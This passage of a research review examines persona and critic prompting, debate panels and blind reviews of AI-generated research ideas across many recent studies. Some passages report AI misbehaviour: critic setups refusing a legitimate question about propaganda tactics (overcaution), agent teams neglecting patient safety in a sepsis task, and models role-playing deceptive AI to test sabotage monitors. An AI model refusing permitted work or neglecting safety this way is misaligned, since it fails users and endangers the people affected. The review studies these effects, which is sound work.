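The drop on MMLU may also be partly an artifact of the scoring. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the question, rather than having it write an answer, so anything that disturbs the choice of letter looks like lost knowledge. With a long prompt about being a helpful assistant, used in place of a matching expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The same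 prompt lowered its score by only about six points on the miscellaneous questions. A model that had only lost access to some facts should not do worse than guessing, so the persona probably disturbed the choice of letter as well.

Expert personas can also damage written reasoning. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, because only a double one gives less. When told to act as a math expert, it counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" that give less than 3. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, but Mistral-7B's average score on the math questions in MT-Bench also fell, from 9.05 without a persona to 6.10 with the matching expert persona. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 8.50 to 8.35.

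Hu and colleagues also tested two small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through problems at length before it answers. On reasoning, coding and science questions, all the personas raised these models' scores, whether or not the expertise matched the question. Averaged over all of MT-Bench, however, only one of the two improved:

| Model | No persona | Average of all twelve personas | Matching expert |
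|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 |

Assigning the role of a writer or a humanities scholar therefore helped these models about as much as assigning the matching expert. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains came from the added context, which strengthens the chain of reasoning, and not from the expertise. That fits the early results on GPT-3.5, but every prompt in this comparison assigned a role. An equally long text without a role would be a better test of whether context alone is enough. The added context also didn't always help. On MMLU, assigning a matching expert cut R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 52.6% to 34.4%.

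### Answers that look more expert

Exam scores can't measure how a role changes a long written answer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The prompts gave the model no role, a plain expert role ("You are an expert economist"), or a role selected for each question from a library of 38 detailed prompts. One selection method picked the role whose text was most similar to the question, and the other had a second model choose from the closest matches. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers on a five-point scale without being shown which prompt had produced them.

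| Prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.390 |
| Plain expert role | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.373 |
| Role selected by similarity | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 | 4.349 |
| Role selected by a model | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.382 |

When a model selected the role, expertise depth rose by 0.285, but clarity fell by 0.346 and accuracy by 0.049. The average of all six scores hardly changed, because the gain in depth and a smaller gain in safety offset the losses. Reporting only depth or only the average would therefore hide the losses in clarity and accuracy.

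Answers with selected roles were longer and often contained more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. A reader might take these features as signs of expertise, but a model can add them without knowing more about the question. Similarly, the vague framework proposal described earlier would seem deeper if it named three threat models and discussed distribution shift at greater length, but it would still contain no prediction that an experiment could refute.

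Another language model, Claude Haiku, scored the answers for accuracy without checking them against a key. LLM judges can favor long answers and professional vocabulary, so Claude Haiku may have overrated the depth of answers written in a role. If the same bias affected its accuracy scores, the true effect of the role on accuracy would be worse than the table suggests. Xiao and colleagues therefore caution that their scores are not definitive measurements of what people prefer.

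The effect also depended on the kind of question. When users wanted advice, for example about chest pain, answers averaged 4.403 with a role selected by a model and 4.376 without a role. When they wanted an explanation, for example of how higher interest rates reduce inflation, answers averaged 4.319 with the role and 4.435 without. Caution and professional framing are part of good medical advice, but they can make an explanation less clear. Much conceptual alignment work consists of making an argument clear enough for others to criticize, so a loss of clarity would matter there too.

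### Stronger results for personas, and how to read them

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, report much better results for expert roles. They combined a role with an instruction to think step by step and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. Their method beat both a plain question and the standard step-by-step instruction in about two-thirds of the model-benchmark pairs.

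But the comparison was biased in favor of the role prompts. Khan and colleagues tried different roles and three positions for the role text, then reported the best combination for each model and benchmark. For three of the OpenAI models, they tried eight roles, which made 24 prompts, compared with one for each baseline. If none of the 24 had any real effect, and each score varied randomly and independently with a standard deviation of about two points, the best would still score about four points too high on average. Choosing the prompt on some questions and testing it on others would avoid this bias. Khan and colleagues also did not run significance tests on the individual comparisons.

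Their largest gain, Gemma3-12B's rise from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA, has another likely explanation, which is that the role led the model to write answers the scoring program could read. The program looked for the first part of the output that fitted the expected answer format. Without a role, the model scored little better on AQuA than the 20% expected from guessing among five options, yet it solved about 86% of the problems in a different set of math questions, where it had to supply a number. Its AQuA score without the role therefore probably understated its ability in algebra. On OpenBookQA, a test of science facts and common sense, the same model fell from 85.4% to 51.4% with the role.

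Some of the gains are harder to dismiss. To save money, Khan and colleagues chose roles for OpenAI's GPT-4o by testing them on the smaller GPT-4o mini. With those roles, GPT-4o's score rose from 72.4% to 80.3% on AQuA, but fell slightly on OpenBookQA and the other set of math problems.

If expertise caused such gains, the wrong role should remove them. It often did, and most models scored far lower as poets or comedians than as the chosen expert. But GPT-4o mini scored 79.5% on AQuA as a politician and 78.7% with its best expert role, so for that model, at least, the algebra score didn't depend on claiming to know mathematics.

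### Newer models and open-ended tasks

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers took requests from real chat logs in which a user had assigned a role, and made a copy of each with the role removed. They gave both versions the same extra constraints that a program could check, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five exchanges.

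An LLM judge scored the answers with a checklist based on the request without its role, so the checklist did not reward a model for staying in character. These are the changes that the role caused for five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale:

| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Obeying all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
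| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |

Depth rose clearly in six of the eight models, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama-3.3-70B. The result is better evidence than an LLM judge's impression of expertise. The gain remained when Ji and colleagues compared answers of similar length, and when LLM judges from three other companies rescored a sample. Three people who scored 100 pairs with the same checklists also agreed closely with the original judge about depth.

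In one case, a user wanted a method for detecting and preventing sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the request also said "as a data scientist", it proposed a way to handle the small number of septic patients in the data. It also warned that large amounts of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The generic answer lacked these relevant points, so a role can bring out knowledge that the model has but doesn't use by default. A user might get the same points by asking which features of these patients should change the method, but the experiment didn't test this.

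The results for correctness are much less reliable. Qwen3.5-397B judged the answers for the table, but it was also one of the models tested and showed the largest gain in correctness. When Ji and colleagues used judges from other companies, the average effect on correctness changed sign. The experiment therefore supports a gain in depth for most models, but does not show whether their answers became more or less correct.

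A program checked whether each answer obeyed the constraints, so the loss on this measure doesn't depend on a judge. GPT-5.4 met all the constraints 78.4% of the time without a role and 58.3% with one. The losses were largest for constraints on the answer's content and smaller for those on its form. Prompts for safety research often constrain content too, for example by asking for one prediction and a result that would refute it. If a role made the model more likely to neglect these demands, it could turn a testable proposal into an imitation of one. However, the loss may not carry over to research, because a rule against using a certain word is arbitrary, while a good researcher would want to state a prediction anyway.

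Ji and colleagues found that models playing a role were also slightly more likely to make specific claims without support, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for length. Among 321 role-playing answers from Qwen3.5-397B that included such claims, about a third involved statistics, and a quarter involved named people, organizations or other entities. The judge didn't look anything up, so some of these claims may be true. But in a research proposal, a false statistic can make an untested idea look established.

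None of these experiments required a model to find a new research question, design a study or judge whether an argument about alignment is sound. The closest tasks are the open-ended requests from chat logs, which mostly require applying existing knowledge. The only persona results for models trained to reason at length come from the two small models that learned from DeepSeek-R1 and from whatever reasoning the newer commercial models did in the chat-log experiment. An exam question also has one right answer, whereas a researcher may want twenty different ideas and can discard the bad ones.

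A role could be useful even if it doesn't raise the average quality of the answers. Accuracy improved a great deal when Zheng and colleagues chose the best of 162 roles for each question afterwards, and a researcher who can recognize a good idea can choose in a similar way. But sampling the same model 162 times without a role also produces variety. To credit the roles, an experiment would have to show that they yield more good ideas than the same number of attempts without them.

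## Controlled tests of critic personas and groups of personas

A varied set of ideas is useful only if someone can pick out the good ones. Many users ask the model to do this too, and tell it to act as a hostile reviewer, hoping it will stop approving whatever it reads. This usually makes its answers harsher, but the model may just reject more of everything without getting better at finding real flaws.

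### Judging research proposals

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge the soundness of 1,099 machine-learning proposals. To make each proposal, they had a model extract the hypothesis and experimental plan, but not the results, from a paper submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They labelled a proposal sound if the conference's reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of at least 3 and flawed if the average was at most 2, and dropped the rest. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged each proposal.

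With a standard prompt, the models on average passed 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the flawed ones. When an aggressive prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly rigorous, they passed 19.9% of the flawed proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones.

Suppose a team has 100 proposals, of which 30 are sound. At these average rates, the results would be:

| Filter | Sound proposals passed | Flawed proposals passed | Share of passed proposals that are sound |
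|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Standard prompt | 27.5 | 51.8 | 35% |
| Aggressive prompt | 10.9 | 13.9 | 44% |

The standard prompt hardly filters the proposals. The aggressive prompt leaves about 25, more than half of them flawed, and discards 19 of the 30 sound ones. If each proposal that passes takes a week to test, the team spends 3.3 weeks per sound proposal with no filter, 2.9 with the standard prompt and 2.3 with the aggressive one. A team with far more ideas than time might accept losing sound proposals to save that time, but a team hoping to find one exceptional idea would have about a 64% chance of discarding it.

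### Stricter or better at judging

If a reviewer scores each proposal out of ten and passes those above a threshold, raising the threshold rejects more flawed proposals but also more sound ones, without changing the scores. A reviewer whose scores better separate sound proposals from flawed ones can reject more flawed proposals without losing more sound ones.

Ho and colleagues also tested ScholarEval, which searches the literature and scores a proposal from 0 to 10. Every proposal passed with a pass mark of 6, and raising the pass mark to 8 rejected 34% of the flawed proposals and 27% of the sound ones.

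One way to measure how well a reviewer tells sound proposals from flawed ones is to subtract the percentage of flawed proposals that pass from the percentage of sound ones that pass. A reviewer who ignored the content would have an expected gap of zero at any level of strictness, and a perfect reviewer would have a gap of 100 points. The average gap was 17.8 points with the standard prompt and 16.3 with the aggressive one. The aggressive prompt made the models much stricter but, on average, no better at distinguishing sound proposals from flawed ones.

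The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Gap with standard prompt | Gap with aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.4 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 15.4 |

A critic prompt that helps one model can make another useless as a critic. With the aggressive prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals, so its verdicts gave no information about any individual proposal. With the standard prompt, it had the largest gap in the experiment.

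Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash seem to have improved, but the gap also depends on where the threshold is. A reviewer who passes nearly everything will have a small gap even if the underlying scores are good. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study this kind of judgment, corrects for the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of sound proposals that pass, F is the share of flawed ones that pass, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, moving the threshold doesn't change d′. With the aggressive prompt instead of the standard one, d′ fell from 1.33 to 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.22 to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. Their gaps probably widened because the standard prompt had left their thresholds far too low. The aggressive prompt moved the thresholds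 to a more useful place, which is still a practical benefit.

The labels are imperfect because the ICLR reviewers had seen the results of the experiments and the models had not. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. Measured against these judgments, the average gap fell from 26 points with the standard prompt to 17.5 with the aggressive one. With the aggressive prompt, the models rejected 61.3% of the sound proposals whose papers the conference had chosen for special presentation, and 63.8% of sound proposals overall. We would expect a larger difference if the models were rejecting "sound" proposals for flaws that the conference's reviewers had missed.

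The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a persona. The standard prompt already makes the model an "expert ML researcher and peer reviewer". The aggressive prompt makes it a "strict ML area chair" (the person who oversees a group of reviewers) and also tells it to reject by default. That rule alone could explain all of the added strictness. A better test would use four prompts: one with the area-chair role, one with the reject-by-default rule, one with both, and one with neither. If the rule alone gave the same results as both together, the role would be unnecessary.

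### Finding a flaw and acting on it

A researcher who asks for criticism usually needs the objections more than the verdict. Ho and colleagues scored only the verdicts, but some of their other results suggest where the models go wrong. In 100 sound proposals, they replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiment no longer tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions. It can recognize a gross mismatch, but with the same standard prompt it approved about 35% of the proposals with naturally occurring flaws.

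In some cases the model identified the problem and passed the proposal anyway. One proposal was for a speech system that learns from both sound and video but later runs on only one of them, supposedly to save computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan didn't measure how much computation the system would use, even though the proposal claimed efficiency. It still rated the proposal as sound, giving more weight to the familiar datasets and good comparisons. A stricter persona might have rated the proposal as unsound without finding any new problems.

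Post-training, which rewards models for being agreeable, made almost no difference to this leniency in the one model that Ho and colleagues checked, a version of Qwen3.5. The model passed 81.0% of the flawed proposals before post-training and 80.8% after it. If that holds for other models, a persona that is merely less polite won't solve the problem.

Experts could test whether a critic persona finds more flaws by marking each objection as correct or incorrect without knowing which prompt produced it. The baseline should be the same model, asked plainly for the proposal's most serious weaknesses. If the critic raises twelve objections and the baseline raises four, but each gets three right, the critic has found no more flaws and its output takes longer to read.

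### Critics that look for harm

Critic personas have done much better at catching harmful answers. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, told a model to answer as an assistant that is privately also a mother and a school principal. Critics in those two roles then accepted the answer or asked for changes, for up to two rounds. The comparison method used a list of safety principles in place of the roles, with the same number of rounds. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, DeepSeek-V3 gave these shares of unsafe answers:

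| Method | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| No added instructions | 81.4% |
| Principles, no critic | 53.2% |
| Roles, no critics | 59.0% |
| Principles, with critic | 32.0% |
| Roles, with critics | 3.6% |

Without critics, the roles helped slightly less than the principles. Most of the improvement came when critics playing the mother and the principal reviewed the answer. The main comparison doesn't include a critic that checks for harm without a role or a list of principles, so it is uncertain how much the role itself contributed.

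A critic can also lower the number of unsafe answers by rejecting more of everything, as the aggressive prompt did with research proposals. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the method harmed general abilities, and Qwen3-8B's average score on standard reasoning tests fell only from 55.1 to 54.6. But exam questions don't look dangerous, so these scores don't measure how often the critics would block harmless requests that look dangerous. In one of the paper's examples of success, the model refuses to explain how people try to discredit legitimate dissent, which a historian of propaganda could have good reason to ask about.

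The best critic was a less obvious role, "mother". On another benchmark, it worked better than the more abstract "parent". When Qwen3-8B chose its own role for each request, it tended to pick plausible ones such as "content moderator". With critics, its answers were safe 85.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% when its role was always "mother". The difference is small, and Zhou and colleagues had picked "mother" partly for its score on the same benchmark. Still, the result is a reason to test a role such as "skeptical alignment researcher" before assuming that it makes the best critic of alignment work.

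### Playing an adversary

Models may also be poor at playing an adversary. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among four moral levels. Other language models scored the performances, deducting points for out-of-character lines according to how severe the lapse was. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good but flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models had most trouble with manipulation and deceit, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression.

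The gap between paragons and villains is modest, roughly equal to the 0.6 or so points that the scoring formula deducts for a single minor inconsistency. The test also measures acting rather than criticism. An honest reviewer looking for flaws needs none of a villain's traits, so the result is only weak evidence about hostile reviewers.

How well a model plays a character matters more when a safety researcher asks it to play a deceptive AI and look for ways around a set of safeguards. A character that makes open threats would be a poor test of a monitor designed to catch quiet sabotage, and the researcher might conclude too much if the monitor passed. Yi and colleagues found that a model's general quality as a chatbot poorly predicted how well it played villains, so a researcher can't assume that the best available model will make the best adversary.

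### Debates and review panels

Other methods use several personas at once. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. One copy may be assigned to play devil's advocate and oppose whatever the others favor. Different roles are supposed to make the copies' mistakes less alike, so that one copy catches what another misses.

A debate also uses more computation than a single answer, and a fair test has to account for that. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the right control is a majority vote among nine answers from the same model without assigned roles. Suppose one answer to a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time. If errors were independent, the vote would be right about 90% of the time, so a debate that was right 85% of the time would be more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than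 the vote. In practice the vote would gain less, because answers from one model share many errors. The case for mixed personas depends on whether they reduce the number of shared errors.

Because a devil's advocate must object to everything, its objections are not evidence of a flaw, just as GPT-5.4's blanket rejections were not. Someone still has to judge whether its argument is right. If another copy of the model does that, the debate depends on the same weak discrimination that Ho and colleagues measured.

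Kulkarni (2026) describes a more elaborate panel in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*. It is part of Algorithmist, a system of AI agents Kulkarni built that designs algorithms, proves properties of them and writes the code. Some agents act as researchers. Others review the work for errors in the proof, lack of novelty, bugs in the code, drift from the original problem and failure in extreme cases. A "meta reviewer" combines their reports into a list of revisions, and the researcher agents try again. Nearly every result took about ten rounds and close to a million tokens.

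Early drafts almost always had substantial problems, such as incomplete proofs, bugs or exaggerated claims, and the reviewers caught many of them. Algorithmist also found an error in a 2020 data privacy paper that Kulkarni had co-written. The paper claimed that a certain method protects users' data, but Algorithmist constructed a counterexample with only three items. Kulkarni reports that a single pass did not reliably find subtle errors of this kind, and that different reviewers tended to catch different types of failure.

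But ten rounds of review would probably beat a single pass even without personas. If each review has an independent 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, ten reviews will find it 97% of the time. False objections also accumulate. If each review has an independent 20% chance of raising one, ten reviews will produce at least one about 89% of the time, so a larger panel needs a better way to separate valid objections from false ones.

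Algorithmist's reviewers differed in more than their assigned identities. Kulkarni used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for different roles, and models from different companies may miss different errors whatever their roles. The role files also contained detailed instructions, such as the theory reviewer's instructions to look for hidden assumptions, missing cases and theorems that were stronger than their proofs supported. As with the expert personas that contained a hint, a fair baseline would keep the models, the instructions and the number of rounds, and drop only the assigned identities.

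Kulkarni says the panel doesn't guarantee correctness. Proofs may still have gaps, and Kulkarni had not checked all of them line by line. The agents were good at combining and adapting known methods, but rarely produced new concepts. When a reviewer exposed a flaw, the agents often patched it even though a different approach might have been better. Repeated criticism may therefore improve an idea's soundness more than its novelty.

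### Reviewers without responsibility

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found in 12 tasks that teams of agents reached business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically or safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause of the worse behavior and tested ways to correct it. All its agents were Claude models, and none had an adversarial role.

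In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445.

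A single agent usually put more weight on catching sepsis than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for the team by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Claude Opus 4.6. Two older or smaller models showed little difference.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review, in which the programmers reviewed each other, each had a separate reviewer, or the manager reviewed everyone. They also tried a version of each in which the reviewers had to test whether the whole system was safe and request changes if it wasn't. None of these reliably closed the gap. It worked better to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and free to change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written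 safety specification from the manager. Averaged over the five models, these were the gains over the ordinary team:

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Single agent, no team | +24 points |
| Safety specification only | +15 points |
| Safety lead only | +26 points |
| Safety lead and specification | +32 points |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the teams' worse performance to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix it when they did notice. When a regression controlled for these three behaviors, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This is a correlation, and it relies on another language model's identification of the behaviors from transcripts. The behaviors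 explained less of the gap in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

The safety reviewers had instructions to look at the whole system, so attention to safety was not enough. They could approve a programmer's work or send it back, but the lead was responsible for the final result and could fix it. That difference in authority probably explains why the lead did better, though the experiment didn't vary authority and responsibility separately.

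Part of the gain also came from a shift in the threshold for treatment, since a program can catch more sepsis by treating more people. The gain therefore doesn't show that the lead made the program better at recognizing sepsis. Srinivasan and colleagues intended the shift, because they wanted the team to make the same trade-off as a single agent. A similar lead on a research team might check that the experiment still tests the original hypothesis, and correct the code if it doesn't. A test of this should include a single agent as a control, because in the sepsis task the lead alone did only about as well as one agent working without a team.

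## Expert reviews and trials of AI-generated research ideas

A reviewer or a safety lead can only improve a project that somebody has already proposed. To test whether models can propose good projects, researchers have asked experts to rate AI-generated ideas without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one, and have then carried out some of the ideas. The most careful experiments come from natural-language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language.

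### Rating ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 104 NLP researchers for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Forty-nine wrote one proposal each, 79 reviewed proposals, and some did both. Each proposal described a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as math, factuality or safety. The writers had ten days and spent an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals.

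The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, the agent retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200. It then compared full proposals in pairs over five rounds and ranked them by wins. Reviewers saw the top-ranked proposals and another set that Si had picked by hand from the agent's output. A model rewrote every proposal, human or AI, in the same style. In a small check, experts could then tell the human and AI proposals apart only half the time, no better than guessing.

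| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas' slightly lower feasibility scores could easily be due to chance. Individual scores varied so much that, if they follow normal curves, the novelty score from a random review of an AI idea would be higher than that from a random review of a human idea only about 62% of the time.

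The experiment compared the agent's top-ranked ideas with human ideas that weren't necessarily the writers' best. The agent's entries were chosen from about 200 distinct ideas per topic, while 37 of the 49 people came up with their idea during the study. On average, the writers ranked their submitted idea at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. Only 17 of the 49 ideas that Si picked by hand were also in the agent's own selection, and Si's set scored about half a point higher overall, so Si may have spotted good ideas that the agent ranked too low.

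Reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues repeatedly split them into two halves and checked whether both halves put the same ideas near the top and the bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For language-model papers at the ICLR conference, where reviewers can see results, the same measure gave 71.9%. A blind review of proposals can show what experts expect from an idea, but it doesn't test whether they are right.

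### Carrying the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested those expectations by having 43 other researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study. They randomly assigned each researcher a human or an AI idea from that person's preferred topics, which gave 19 projects based on human ideas and 24 based on AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

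| Average score (1 to 10) | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas lost significantly more than human ideas on all four measures. The effectiveness score of AI ideas fell from an expected 6.00 to 4.13, while that of human ideas fell from 4.83 to 4.78, a difference of about 1.8 points. Some of this was to be expected, because the AI ideas in this experiment started with unusually high ratings. The average expected effectiveness of all the AI ideas in the earlier study was about 5.5, but a return to that average would explain only about half a point of the drop.

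The final scores are weaker evidence that the human ideas were better. The human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when each idea was treated as one data point. Both groups scored poorly overall, with 4.0 out of 10 for the human ideas and 3.4 for the AI ideas. A cautious reading is that experts had overrated the AI ideas, which were about as good as typical human ideas or somewhat worse. Only six of the projects were about safety, too few to draw separate conclusions about that topic.

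Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. After seeing the results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small gains. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than a basic prompt that asked for empathy. Another, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had excited reviewers partly because the plan included ratings by native speakers and cultural experts. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead, and a reviewer complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

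The ban on changing the method made the comparison fair, but it also made the projects less like ordinary research. A researcher who saw early on that an idea was failing would normally change it. The experiment therefore can't show how useful AI ideas are as starting points that researchers can rework.

### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a related blind review with newer models, though not a strict replication. Six models with access to research published through 2025 wrote proposals in four areas of computer science. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 of these proposals alongside 96 papers that people published in 2026.

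On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 58 for presentation, compared with 63 for the papers. The gap was much larger for expected success, where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution but lower on feasibility and expected success, though there were only 16 of them.

This comparison favored the human researchers in two ways. They had been able to run their experiments and drop plans that failed. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so the review was much less blind than the 2024 review, and any prejudice against AI writing could have lowered the scores. Most of the models were small, fast versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the strongest models of 2026 might have done better.

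Zhong and colleagues also checked how often AI proposals anticipated the 2026 papers. The models often picked the same problems as human researchers, but rarely the same methods. One paper dealt with models that waste time loading their components, called experts, from slow storage. The researchers retrained the part of the network that chooses experts so that it would reuse recently loaded ones. One AI proposal was to predict which experts the network would need next, without retraining it, although another did propose retraining.

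### Ideas that only look new

Reviewers can also be wrong about whether an idea is new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had 13 experts examine 50 AI-generated research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents, all proposals, with the 2024 study's code. Four more were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and the other ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

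The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. These authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%, deserved such a score. The share was 36% when cases in which the authors couldn't be reached were included. The experts found only two documents completely original.

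One of the confirmed cases was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a published example from the 2024 study. Its method matched one in a 2023 paper on measuring a model's uncertainty step by step, but with different terms. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The 2024 reviewers hadn't noticed the match.

The reviewers could easily have missed copying, since they spent an average of 32 minutes on each review and weren't looking for it. If an idea has one close predecessor and each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of knowing it, there is a 34% chance that none of them does. A reviewer who has read the earlier paper may still not recognize its method under another name. The execution study is consistent with this explanation, since the novelty scores of AI ideas fell by a full point once reviewers saw finished papers, while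 those of human ideas stayed the same.

Automatic detectors missed copied ideas mainly because they couldn't find the source papers. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received both the proposal and the original paper, each recognized about 89% of the copies. When they had to search an academic database first, they caught 51% and 69%. Turnitin, a commercial service that looks for matching text, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 copies they checked.

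The 24% figure can't be compared with a human rate, because the experts didn't examine any proposals written by people. Researchers also reinvent methods, and experts who searched human proposals with the same suspicion might find many cases. Telling experts to presume plagiarism could also bias them, and in four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. But the confirmed cases show that a high novelty rating can't replace a search for earlier work.

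LLM judges aren't a reliable substitute for human reviewers. *HindSight* (2026) reports that, among 200 AI-generated ideas, those an LLM judge rated more novel were less likely to match papers published later (ρ = −0.29). The judge may still have been right, since a truly original idea may take longer to appear in someone else's paper. However, Zhong and colleagues' human reviewers rated the expected success of AI proposals at 47 on average if they had no counterpart among the 2026 papers and 54 if they had one, so the unmatched proposals looked more like weak ideas than missed opportunities.

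### Teams of role-played scientists

Some systems generate ideas by giving personas to several agents. In the Virtual Lab, developed at Stanford University and CZ Biohub San Francisco, a person gives a scientific problem to an agent that plays the principal investigator. That agent decides what expertise the project needs and creates specialist agents, which discuss the problem in meetings. Another agent always plays a critic.

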